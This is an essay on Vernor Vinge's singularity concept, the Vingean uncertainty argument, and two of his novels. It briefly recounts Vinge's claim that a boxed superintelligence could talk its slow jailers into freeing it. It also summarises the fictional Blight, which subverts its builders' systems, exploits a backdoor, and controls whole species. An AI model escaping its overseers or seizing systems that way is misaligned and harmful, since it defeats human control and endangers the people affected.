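# Vernor Vinge's Marooned in Realtime and A Fire Upon the Deep: superintelligence in two novels, and their readers in AI safety

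## Why did Vinge think a mind far above ours could not be written or foreseen?

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University until 2000. Three of his novels won science fiction's Hugo Award. *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) are about superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Vinge believed that no human could portray such a mind convincingly or predict what the world would be like once one existed. That belief shaped both novels. Some of Vinge's readers went on to work on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

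Vinge called the arrival of such minds the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and prediction from past human experience fails. Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word in a 1958 tribute to his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge acknowledged the precedent but thought von Neumann had meant something different. In a 2001 magazine interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said von Neumann expected technology to become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. Vinge thought it would be unknowable because technology would create something smarter than people, so that the creative impetus would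 no longer come from us.

### The story that nobody could write

Vinge encountered the problem in his own fiction years before he had a word for it. "Bookworm, Run!", his first sale to an American magazine, appeared in *Analog* in March 1966, when he was 21. In the story, US government researchers connect a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons to a computer memory bank and mistakenly give him access to everything the government knows. Norman escapes from the laboratory and heads for Canada, looking up whatever he needs to evade his pursuers. When he goes too far for the data link to hold, he becomes an ordinary chimpanzee again. The Americans resolve never to try this on a human being. Then they learn that the Soviet Union has already done it to a dog and plans to enhance one of its leaders next, and they fear they will have to do the same.

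The obvious sequel was the story of the first amplified human, but Vinge never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent him a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in an author's note on page 47 of his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. That page made a lasting impression on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became an AI safety researcher. Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, quotes the note at length in its entry *Vinge's Law*.

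Vinge concluded that a writer should keep supermen offstage, or write about them while they are children or in disguise. He added an option Campbell had never mentioned, which was to write about the superman when he is senile. Each device either keeps the great mind off the page or reduces it to a level the author can portray. Norman had caused no such trouble, because a chimpanzee with a library in his head does not have to be cleverer than the author.

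### From a writer's problem to a forecast

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used the term "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his own list of his nonfiction, calls a January 1983 opinion column in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the column he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and he compared the transition to the center of a black hole, which no observer can see into. Most of the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is about writing science fiction. Vinge wrote that the prospect already haunted science fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He said that a writer setting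 a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

In the 1987 note, Vinge added that a bright fellow like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but that such extrapolation is forever beyond a dog. Twain lacked only information, which somebody could have given him, while no amount of information would let a dog make the prediction. If superintelligence is as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, more study will not help us foresee it, and the best a writer can do is creep up on the singularity and "hang ten at its edge".

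Six years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) turned the writer's complaint into a general forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He named four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, the new minds would drive further progress, including by making still better minds even faster. The British statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought that Good had understood the mechanism but passed over its worst consequence, that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits.

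In the essay, Vinge based his case for unpredictability partly on speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left animals. But Vinge did not think speed was the most important difference. He called a human-level mind that runs very fast "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. To illustrate, he asked his audience to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. In *Technological Singularity*, the revised text he published the same winter, Vinge (1993) suggested that strongly superhuman beings might copy and merge pieces of themselves, or grow and shrink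 their self-awareness to suit the problem. If so, even the idea of a separate person, on which every novel depends, might not apply to them.

Vinge thought science fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the effect, because writers of "hard" science fiction try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their posthuman fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed like something only posthumans would build.

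Reasoning mainly from the steady improvement of computer hardware, Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never come, perhaps because nobody learned to automate the design of very complex systems. In late 2026, with four years of that window left, several prominent forecasts fall inside it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Three months earlier, their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had expected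 a longer wait. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also that there are many skeptics. Vinge's dates may well prove right. That would support his reading of the hardware trend, but it would not show whether he was right that a mind far above ours cannot be foreseen.

### What a weaker mind can know about a stronger one

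Yudkowsky condensed Campbell's letter into the rule, known as Vinge's Law, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know what a smarter character would think, the author would have to think it too.

Authors can cheat, and Arbital lists several ways to do it from Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters. An author can go back and plant in chapter two the object the hero will need in chapter nine, choose which puzzles the hero meets, and decree that a plan that merely sounds brilliant will work. The science fiction writer Larry Niven similarly noted that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These methods make a character quicker or luckier than the author, but they can't supply a thought the author was incapable of having. The Law therefore has exceptions for weak superhumanity but holds up much better for the strong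 kind.

Outside fiction, the same rule is called Vinge's Principle, which says that one cannot exactly predict the actions of an agent smarter than oneself. The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play Kasparov as well as it did by making those moves yourself. You cannot play that well, so you cannot predict its moves, and neither could its programmers unless they were equally good at chess. The argument requires a game complex enough that nobody already knows the best play. It fails for noughts and crosses, where a child can learn the perfect move in every position.

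We can predict some things about a smarter mind even when we can't predict its exact actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives an example from chess. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 percent chance. These odds are well calibrated, since exactly one of the 20 moves will occur. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the odds you would have given for Deep Blue in the same position. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players on every turn, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

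The chance that your opponent wins is a sum over the moves it might make now:

P(win) = Σ P(move) × P(win | move)

P(move) is 0.05 for every move and for both players. The players differ in the other factor, the chance of a win given that this player chose that move. Deep Blue plays a move *x* only when EU[*x*] > EU[*y*] for every alternative *y*, where EU is its search's estimate of its chance of winning. When you see it play *x*, you learn that a very strong player examined all 20 moves and rated this one highest, and you know it will choose its later moves the same way. When RandomBlue plays *x*, you learn only which number came up. The 5 percent accurately described how RandomBlue chooses, but for Deep Blue it measured your ignorance. With unlimited computing power you would lose this odd pair of beliefs, because you could work out where every move led and would no longer spread your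 odds evenly.

Suppose you know enough chess to give a strange-looking rook move only a 1 percent chance of being played. If Deep Blue plays it, you conclude that the move is better than you realized and lower your estimate of your chances of winning, but if RandomBlue plays it, you expect to win sooner.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's next action while being confident of the outcome it will bring about. Vinge's Principle implies that we cannot know the agent's exact actions, but we may still know other things about it. Vinge reasoned this way in his 1993 essay when he considered locking up a superintelligence. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He did not say what the advice would be, and his conclusion did not depend on it.

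Chess is an easy case, though, because everyone knows that Deep Blue's goal is to win. When we don't know a mind's goals, we have much less basis for a confident forecast of the outcome. But we may still be able to infer something. Arbital gives the example of finding superconducting cables in a giant alien machine. We could guess that the cables move power efficiently, and that some intelligence wanted power moved, without knowing what the power was for.

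Vinge's statements of the claim vary in strength. In a 1995 *Wired* piece, archived by Elon University, he said that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. Three years later the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and their most frequent criticism was of the unknowability claim. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and so should be able to grasp the general nature of minds well above their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the claim were fully true, nobody would have any reason to try to steer the singularity toward a good result, since nobody could tell what any present action would lead to.

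Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson and that he had come to find the more level-headed view increasingly plausible, though his intuition still favored the strong one. In the same discussion, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The chess example supports a claim of roughly this strength. In 2003, however, Vinge returned to the stronger claim, telling Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to those of us before it.

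Researchers later met the same difficulty when studying agents that design their own successors. Such an agent has to approve a design without knowing exactly what the successor will do, so it must reason in general terms, showing that any action the successor takes will meet some condition. Arbital's name for this reasoning is "Vingean reflection", and tiling agents theory is the attempt to make it mathematically precise.

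Knowing that Deep Blue will win is of some use to a forecaster, but a novelist has to show how it wins. In *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge avoids this problem by skipping the singularity and following characters who were all absent when it happened. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he confines superintelligence to a distant region of the galaxy, so that the minds elsewhere are ones a human author can write.

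## How does Marooned in Realtime tell of a singularity that no character saw?

The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* all miss the singularity because they are inside bobbles when it comes. A bobble is a mirrored sphere inside which time stops for a set period. Someone who sets a bobble for a century comes out a hundred years later, no older, and cannot go back. Until then, nothing outside can damage the bobble or reach its contents. In the previous novel, *The Peace War* (1984), a government called the Peace Authority uses bobbles to control the world. Later, some people bobble themselves to escape punishment, and others do it hoping to skip a few centuries while their investments grow.

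Most of these travelers aim for the 24th, 25th or 26th century. They find ruins, because the rest of mankind disappeared at some point in the 23rd. Those who brought no supplies starve or scrape by for a few years. Better-equipped groups bobble forward again, hoping civilization will have revived, and find forest growing over what was left of it. The few who can do much better left near the end of the 22nd century, when one person could own more than a whole nation had owned in the 20th. Vinge calls them high-techs and those who left earlier low-techs.

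Wil Brierson, the book's detective, is a low-tech who never chose to travel into the future. He was investigating a minor embezzlement in the 21st century when somebody bobbled him for a thousand centuries. The law of his day treated bobbling a person for more than a hundred years as manslaughter. Brierson is unharmed, but he has lost his wife, his children and everyone else he knew.

### The last three hundred people

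The main story takes place fifty million years from now. The opening chapters, reissued in German as *Gestrandet in der Realzeit* (2018), show an Earth with rearranged continents and tribes of fishing monkeys on the beaches. Yelén and Marta Korolev, a high-tech couple, have spent those years collecting survivors and have settled them in a town in the hills of the former Indonesia. They want to restart civilization and eventually reach a singularity of their own, but the town has fewer than two hundred inhabitants, too few for this. A hundred more people, members of the old Peace Authority, are still in a bobble that was meant to last only fifty years. It now lies forty kilometers under Cambodia at the edge of the magma, and everyone inside will burn when it bursts.

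The Korolevs raise the bobble by setting off hundred-megaton bombs until the rock above it melts and it floats up. In a few seconds they release more energy than all of mankind's wars combined. Steve Fraley, who still calls himself president of the Republic of New Mexico, objects that the people inside are mass murderers, but the Korolevs ignore him. The low-techs have to shovel the ash off their houses by hand. The rescued bobble may not burst for several thousand years, so the Korolevs decide to bobble the whole town until it does.

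When the town comes out of the bobbles again, Marta is dead. Somebody had broken into the Korolevs' computers, shut her out when the bobbles closed, and changed the settings so that nobody would emerge in time to save her. Fantasy Book Cafe's *Marooned in Realtime* recounts that she lived alone on the planet for another forty years and died of old age. An ordinary murder would have been nearly impossible, because the Korolevs' castle protected its owners from knives and missiles. In a passage quoted by Switzer (2014), Vinge describes it as a place "where no sparrow could fall unremarked".

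Yelén asks Brierson to find the murderer because he is the only survivor with experience of solving crimes. He is less remarkable than she may think. Walton (2009) explains in *Murder in deep time* that Brierson's son grew up and wrote a series of books with his lost father as the hero, so people born later take Brierson for a famous detective. The suspects are the high-techs, since nobody else could have broken into the system, and he can't rule out Yelén herself. As he interviews them, he also hears what each believes about the larger disappearance.

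### The evidence about the disappearance

The physical evidence is poor. Most of the people who came out first after the disappearance lacked the equipment to study what they saw. The 23rd century kept its records in enormous databases that became unreadable within decades. Fewer records survive from that time than from the Maya.

Juan Chanson, a high-tech archaeologist, has spent centuries finding and questioning early travelers. He is sure that aliens exterminated mankind. His evidence includes pictures of a fifty-kilometer crater where Los Angeles stood and a lake where Beijing was, reconstructed graffiti about an invasion, and a punched metal tape that an explorer found on Pluto's moon Charon. He infers a massive attack on a population that was somehow helpless. Rohan Dasgupta, a low-tech who came out in 2465, tells him that Delhi was in ruins but had no trace of nuclear or laser weapons.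 Chanson answers that Dasgupta saw only a small part of the picture.

The exchange weakens Chanson's theory but does not refute it, since invaders need not have bombed every city. But nobody can tell from a crater who made it, so his case for outsiders rests on the graffiti and the tape, which the other survivors know mainly through his interpretation. Monica Raines, an artist with a low opinion of people, thinks that mankind destroyed itself, and the craters fit her view just as well. Her view also fits the history of the period, as a world war and a series of plagues had killed billions earlier in Vinge's future. A plague would even explain Delhi, because it empties a city without knocking anything down.

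Jason Mudge, a religious believer, holds that the Second Coming took the human race away. No ruin or crater could count against this belief. A reviewer of the collected edition on a readers' site, kundor, remarked that the book makes the parallel between the singularity and the Rapture explicit. The comparison later became a joke at the expense of people who look forward to the singularity, but the novel uses it seriously. Mudge and the believers in a singularity disagree completely about the cause, yet both would expect to find much the same thing, a world whose people have gone.

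The last explanation is that mankind transcended, becoming so much more intelligent that it no longer lived in any way the survivors would recognize. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), an essay on the novel, ascribes this view to two of the high-techs, Tunç Blumenthal and Della Lu. Blumenthal's testimony carries special weight because he was the last of them to leave ordinary time, and so saw the most of what was coming. In the essay's example of how fast things were moving by then, one group of slightly superhuman people in the early 23rd century learned to distill antimatter directly from the sun and to build a time machine, and two years later a slightly more intelligent group found such projects boring.

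There are similar gaps among the survivors, as high-techs who left only a few years apart have noticeably different equipment. A reader commenting on Walton's review, working from memory, described a couple who spent their life savings on the best machines available before bobbling themselves. The reader also recalled another couple who left a few months later with far better equipment, though they had packed for something like a camping trip.

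In the novel's main speech for transcendence, which Stephens (2015) quotes at length in *The Technological Singularity*, the speaker extends this curve. Progress had been exponential for centuries, and forecasts that sounded absurd, such as men on the moon, kept coming true. By 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself, on which all other progress depends. The speaker guesses that by the middle of the century they could achieve any goal that anyone could state objectively and without contradiction. Fifty years later, they would still have had goals, but not ones we could understand. The speaker therefore rejects Chanson's name for the event, "the Extinction", and says "It was a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down".

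This is a good argument that the people of 2250 were beyond the survivors' understanding, but a weaker one that they are still alive somewhere. A society that powerful could also have destroyed itself more thoroughly than any before it, and its people, who found antimatter boring, might have died of something nobody from 2200 could have imagined.

### Della Lu's two dead civilizations

Lu's evidence comes from exploring the galaxy. She was once an agent of the Peace Authority and has since lived some nine thousand years, most of them alone. She found that intelligent life is extremely rare. The two other civilizations she came across had vanished long ago, much as mankind did, and neither had left clear proof of the cause.

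Her discovery bears on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations in such a large, old galaxy. The novel suggests that few planets produce intelligent life, since evolution, in a line quoted by thehappybooker, "has no special tendency toward sapience", and that the civilizations that do arise quickly pass through a singularity and drop out of sight. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* discusses a related idea under its later name, the transcension hypothesis. A comment under *An optimistic solution to the Fermi paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the idea already appears in this novel.

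The two other disappearances Lu found make a purely local accident less likely, but Chanson could still say that the same killers had visited all three worlds, and Raines could still say that intelligent species always destroy themselves. Lu's finding supports transcendence only for somebody who already considers it the likeliest fate of an advancing civilization. For transcendence to answer the Fermi paradox also requires a lot, because every civilization would have to leave without leaving behind anything that kept spreading through the galaxy.

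### One mystery solved

Brierson works out that the murderer is Chanson. Marta kept a diary during her forty years alone, and Walton calls it both the key to the killer's identity and the reason the book bears rereading. When Brierson leads Chanson to believe that the investigation is closing in, Chanson seizes control of every high-tech's machines except Lu's and attacks. Lu wins, but the fighting destroys much of the colony's equipment and kills about half of the people left alive. Brierson also exposes a second villain, who had sabotaged the Korolevs' medical equipment and their store of fertilized human eggs. This man has his own hidden store of eggs and the machinery to bring them to term. Brierson captures both when the man flees, so the human race can recover. Yelén decides Chanson's punishment.

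Kirkus Reviews called the book a "splendid long-range sequel", while Publishers Weekly judged it "a bust" as a mystery, with too many stick-figure characters, and preferred some of the sidelights.

The disappearance remains unsolved. Chanson's guilt is a reason to distrust the evidence he selected, but it does not make his theory false. Brierson can work out who stranded Marta because she left an account he can understand, and because the killer had human fears and plans. He has no such account from the people of 2250, and he might not be able to follow one if he did.

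### The approach and the aftermath

Smith (2024), in *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, observes that the bobble novels avoid portraying a superhuman mind by dividing the world in time. The reader learns what people could do in 2100, in 2200 and a few years after that, and then sees an empty planet. Each step is larger than the one before and takes less time. The reader has to imagine the next step, and soon can't do so in any detail.

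The high-techs help the reader feel the gap. To Brierson they are almost magicians. They can melt part of Cambodia in an afternoon and summon any memory with a thought. Yet they come from only the early part of the climb toward the singularity. They can repair or rebuild everything they own except their most advanced tools, so even the technology of their own day is partly beyond them. Even with their machines and fifty million years to think about it, they cannot say what happened in the century after they left.

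Smaller failures of understanding occur throughout the book. Tammy Robinson, a girl born ten million years after the disappearance, tells Brierson that she could not bear to stay in one period, because it would be like spending her life in a house at the bottom of a valley and hearing stories about other places. He doesn't share this feeling. When he tells her how he lost his family, she seems more amazed than sorry. The two differ in experience, not intelligence, so the comparison with a superhuman mind is loose. Still, if Brierson and a friendly seventeen-year-old can't quite follow each other, he has little hope of understanding the people who vanished.

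### Dead or departed?

Some critics find a firmer answer in the novel than it gives. In the introduction to *Singularities* (2013), Raulerson writes that Vinge considers and dismisses each rival theory until only transcendence is left, so that human beings "couldn't have simply died off". Stephens reads the book the same way. They are probably right about where Vinge's sympathies lay, but ruling out the alternatives proves a theory only if the list is complete and every alternative fails, and Raines's theory does not fail. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* also concludes that Vinge favored transcendence, but adds that he never quite says so. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* compares the novel's Earth to a playground that an evolving humanity has left behind, whereas its entry on the singularity says only that the novel implies this.

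Brierson's case shows why the question is hard to settle from outside. Legally, the man who bobbled him killed him. To his wife and children, who never saw him again, he might as well have been dead, but he was only somewhere they could not follow. The vanished billions may be in the same position. Michael Schiffer, another commenter on Walton's review, raised a similar doubt about Marta, who lived to something like an ordinary age. He wrote that abandoning a person on an island for forty years is a terrible crime, but that we wouldn't normally call it murder. The high-techs do, because their medicine could have kept her from aging.

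All this makes *Marooned in Realtime* a poor fit for a simple warning about AI. No character blames the disappearance on a machine that turned against its makers, as the Blight does in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In the speech for transcendence, people raise their own intelligence. The one character who insists that a hostile power wiped out mankind turns out to be a murderer, and the Korolevs, who have thought about the singularity for longer than almost anyone, want another one. Vinge dedicated the book to everyone stranded without hope of rescue. If the believers in transcendence are right, that describes the survivors, whom the singularity left behind unharmed. If Raines is right, the survivors are lucky, and the Korolevs are leading them back toward whatever killed everyone else.

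## How does A Fire Upon the Deep put superintelligence on the page?

*A Fire Upon the Deep* ties superintelligence to location. Vinge divides the galaxy into the Zones of Thought, regions whose physics limits how intelligent a mind or machine can be, and the limit rises outward from the core. He first used the Zones in the 1988 story "The Blabber". *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (Brown, 2017) explains them as Vinge's way to escape his own forecasts. In an introduction to the novel, the critic John Clute (2020) finds a forerunner in Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), where the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had been dulling every brain on Earth. Vinge turned the idea behind that single escape into a permanent map of the galaxy.

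The Unthinking Depths are at the center of the galaxy, where almost nothing can think and a crew that strays in becomes too stupid to fly the ship out. The Slow Zone, which contains Earth, surrounds them. People there can be as intelligent as we are, but nothing travels faster than light and machines never become truly intelligent. In the Beyond, the next zone out, ships and messages can travel faster than light, and the best machines approach or reach sentience. Superintelligences can exist in the outermost zone, the Transcend, and people in the lower zones call them Powers.

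The limit also rises gradually within the Beyond, so the crew can tell how high they are from their ship's speed. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* quotes a passage in which the heroes' ship, the *Out of Band II*, starts its descent at almost fifty light-years an hour. Lower down, its computers take longer to work out each jump. By the Middle Beyond it makes ten jumps a second, each a thousandth of a light-year long, or 36 light-years an hour.

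The character Pham Nuwen remembers a voyage from the Slow Zone toward the core, where its organizer expected to find the most advanced civilizations. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the fleet's machines and the crews' minds failed together as the ships neared the Depths, so nobody understood what was killing them.

In the Beyond, unlike in *Marooned in Realtime*, the singularity is a familiar event. Civilizations near the top regularly transcend, and a visitor to one old and stagnant system remarks that nobody there has done so for a thousand years. Those that transcend drop out of contact with everybody below, so ordinary people can live in the same galaxy as the Powers without meeting them. One character compares the lower zones to the deep ocean, which the superior beings at the surface can't easily reach, though they fish and sometimes poison the upper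 waters.

### What people know about Powers

People in the Beyond call the study of Powers applied theology. As Vinge presents it, the field resembles natural history, since they can record what Powers do and sort them into kinds but can't follow their thoughts. Powers may be malevolent, playful or indifferent. Most ignore lesser minds, and most burn out or disappear within a couple of decades, perhaps because they think so much faster than whole civilizations do. In an event remembered as Gods' Doom, the boundary between zones surged outward, killing some Powers and reducing others to human-level minds.

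A few Powers prey on the peoples of the Beyond. The Known Net, the network that links these civilizations, records one of these "Class Two perversions" about once a century. Each normally lasts about ten years and does enormous damage.

Old One is the living Power that the reader sees most closely. It contacts Relay, a communications hub, and offers a huge sum for a human to study. Relay's only human employee, the librarian Ravna Bergsndot, refuses to be sold. Her employer then produces Pham Nuwen, who appears to be a trader revived from an ancient wreck. Ravna spends a night with him before learning that Old One assembled him from human remains, tampered with the records of the wreck and can control him remotely. She is angry and frightened, but SuperSummary notes that she is also triumphant, because nobody from her home world has ever spent eight hours with a Power.

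Old One has to speak through Pham, who is human, so a human author can write its lines. The reader gauges the mind behind them by how much of Relay's network it uses. Early on, Old One takes up nearly 5 percent of the hub's capacity, and the company running the hub doesn't know how to tell so powerful a being to stop. Later it takes up more than 60 percent.

### Opening the archive

The disaster begins with researchers from Straumli Realm, a human civilization high in the Beyond. They set up a base, the High Lab, just inside the Transcend, where an archive has been buried for five billion years. They know that old archives can be dangerous, but they think this one is safe because it is a library with no life or automation of its own, and they will read it with their own machines. The narrator describes the network they build as "faster than anything on Straum, but surely safe".

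The researchers' mistake is to follow the archive's recipes for the programs and equipment needed to read more of it. Their automation carries out the recipes, adds nodes to the network, and then alters the nodes as other recipes direct. In the end, the researchers' own devices are only front ends for machines they do not understand. Nothing in the archive is awake, so it needs somebody to build it a mind. A passage quoted by matt.sh describes the builders it needs as "some naive young race" that would believe its promises.

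The network grows past human intelligence without the staff noticing. Two fragments of it, based on the researchers Arne and Sjana Olsndot, briefly become conscious and see that they are inside something hostile. They also see that the archive contained a second thing, which is hiding them from the hostile one. Some of the staff, by now suspicious, secretly prepare an armed frigate for the adults and a freighter for more than three hundred children in suspended animation.

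The new Power discovers that the frigate is carrying data it wants. It shines a laser on a failure sensor whose signals the ship can't ignore, and gets in through a backdoor it had planted earlier. It takes control within milliseconds, but too late to cancel a jump already begun, and the frigate destroys itself. The Power lets the freighter go because it seems unimportant. Then it examines itself, finds blind spots that somebody put there from the beginning, and realizes that the archive also held the poison that killed it long ago. It erases every copy it can find.

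The freighter carries the Countermeasure, a gray growth on the hull that looks like mold. The Olsndots, who fly the ship, hardly know what it is. In the first chapter, reprinted in the 2011 edition of Vinge's *A Fire Upon The Deep*, their daughter Johanna overhears her mother mention dreams and directions, and say that they are "carrying the answer to all the evil we started". So the family, too, is following instructions it does not understand, though this time the instructions are good.

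### The wrong category

The Power quickly takes over Straumli Realm. Experts on the Net classify it as a Class Two perversion, which implies that it will burn out in about ten years. For a while its expansion slows to the limits they predicted. People begin to call it the Blight. When Ravna asks for Old One's help, Pham refuses on its behalf, because Old One regards the Blight as a nuisance that will soon destroy itself.

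Weeks later the Blight attacks Old One and Relay at the same time. Relay's automation fails and the station falls apart. Old One takes over Pham's body to tell Ravna that the Blight is "Something very old, very big", not a Class Two perversion, and that Old One is being eaten alive.

The experts had used the record sensibly, but it contained nothing like the Blight. They tried to forecast an outcome without knowing the moves, as someone betting on Deep Blue would, but both they and Old One, itself a superintelligence, were wrong about what kind of opponent they faced.

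As Old One dies, it forces as much of itself as it can into Pham's mind. Ravna recognizes this as godshatter, the fragments of a dying Power's knowledge and purpose left in a lesser mind. Yudkowsky later used the word for human values. Pham can't consult the fragments at will. In a line quoted by SuperSummary, he calls his head "god's own crowded attic". He comes to know that the freighter carries something that can hurt the Blight, and he fears that as the godshatter wakes he will become more Old One's tool than a man. The godshatter lets Vinge give Pham a superhuman insight whenever the plot needs one, without showing how anyone reached it.

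### How the Blight takes people

The Blight can't use its full intelligence in the Beyond, so it works there through others. It breaks into computer systems with intelligent messages sent over the Net. After it captures one communications site this way, a warning goes out that anyone who has processed the site's latest messages must physically destroy the receiving systems and every system linked to them, even if this means losing whole solar systems. The Blight also turns populations into remotely operated bodies. Nobody outside knows whether any self-aware minds are left in its territory.

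The Blight's most patient method relies on the Skroderiders, a plantlike species. Two of them, Blueshell and Greenstalk, own the *Out of Band II*, the ship Ravna and Pham take to find the freighter. Each Rider depends on a wheeled cart, the skrode, for movement and short-term memory. The Blight or a predecessor designed the skrodes billions of years ago, and the Blight can control any Rider through them. The crew discover this at a repair stop, when Riders under its control attack them.

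Twirlip of the Mists, a contributor to the Net whose messages arrive badly garbled, almost works out which species the Blight has a hold on. Twirlip asks whether humans have six legs, which points to the Skroderiders, whose skrodes have six wheels. matt.sh reports that Vinge later confirmed everything Twirlip suggests is true. Others on the Net are right to suspect that the Blight has a hold on a whole species, but they wrongly decide that humans spread it, and fanatics destroy Sjandra Kei, the largest human civilization in the Beyond and Ravna's home.

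### The war on Tines World

The freighter has landed at the Bottom of the Beyond, on a medieval world whose people, the Tines, are packs of doglike animals. A pack's members think together by ultrasound, and an animal on its own is not a person. When members die or join, the pack's personality changes. This resembles the merging selves in Vinge's 1993 essay, but at a level of intelligence that a reader can follow.

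The tyrant Lord Steel's soldiers kill Arne and Sjana and capture their son, Jefri. Johanna ends up with Steel's rival, Queen Woodcarver. Steel makes Jefri believe that Woodcarver murdered his family. Jefri calls for help by radio, and Ravna, thinking she is protecting him, arms the people who killed his parents by sending plans for guns and radios from the ship's library.

The *Out of Band II* arrives pursued by the Blight's fleet and an anti-human fleet. Survivors of Sjandra Kei have sacrificed many of their ships to slow the pursuers. The crew help Woodcarver defeat Steel, and a pack containing parts of Flenser, Steel's creator, stops Steel from blowing up the freighter. Pham has distrusted Blueshell since learning about the skrodes. Blueshell insists that he is "not the thrall of some Power" before he burns to death carrying Jefri through a fire.

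### The price of the Countermeasure

Pham lets the Countermeasure grow into his body so that he can guide it. The Countermeasure can move the boundaries between the Zones. First it raises the space around Tines World to something like the High Beyond or even the Low Transcend, drawing on the sun, which fades almost to darkness. This lets the Blight's fleet travel faster too. Ravna watches almost two days of warning shrink to barely two hours, and later to five minutes.

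Then something beyond the Powers responds, and the Slow Zone surges outward by thousands of light-years. The Blight's fleet, still thirty light-years away, can no longer travel faster than light. Earlier fighting destroyed all of its ships that had ramscoops, slower engines that would have worked in the Slow Zone. Pham realizes that his memories are genuine but dies before he can tell Ravna.

The surge also engulfs civilizations that had nothing to do with the Blight. Just before it comes, Ravna thinks of the "trillions who lived in peace" above her. Many of them depended on machines that can't work in the Slow Zone. According to matt.sh, the surge cuts off more than a million solar systems, and tens of thousands of worlds die at once when their automation fails. Other summaries put the deaths in the trillions.

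Whether the Blight dies is less clear. Minne's encyclopedia article *A Fire upon the Deep* (2019) says the surge eliminates it. But SuperSummary's account of the epilogue says Ravna will never know whether the surge rose high enough, and chooses to believe it did. She remains on Tines World with the surviving children, cut off from the rest of the galaxy.

### What Vinge shows and what he leaves out

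Vinge admits the difficulty in the first lines of the novel: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." He then describes mainly how fast the Blight changes, and says almost nothing about what it is changing into. At first each hour is longer for it than all the time before. Soon the same is true of each second, and ten seconds bring "more change than ten thousand years of a human civilization".

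Vinge returns to the problem of describing superintelligence when Pham dies. The narrator says that Pham's last minutes are "beyond any description that might be rendered in the Slowness" and instead offers a simile in which Pham stands on a beach beside Old One, with stars for grains of sand, while the sea draws back and then rises over them. The Countermeasure's workings also remain obscure. Pham learns to use it while nobody is watching, and he tells Ravna only a little of what he learns.

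The novel breaks this restriction in the prologue, where the narrator briefly enters the mind of the Blight as it feels fooled and panics. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a 2003 review of an annotated e-book edition, Meadows complains mildly that the Powers and even the Blight have too human a viewpoint. Meadows also reports a note in which Vinge anticipated the objection, pointing out that beings without such a viewpoint probably wouldn't have much to do with those who have one. This is a fair defense of the aliens, who have to trade and argue with humans, but it works less well for the Blight, because no human witnesses its panic.

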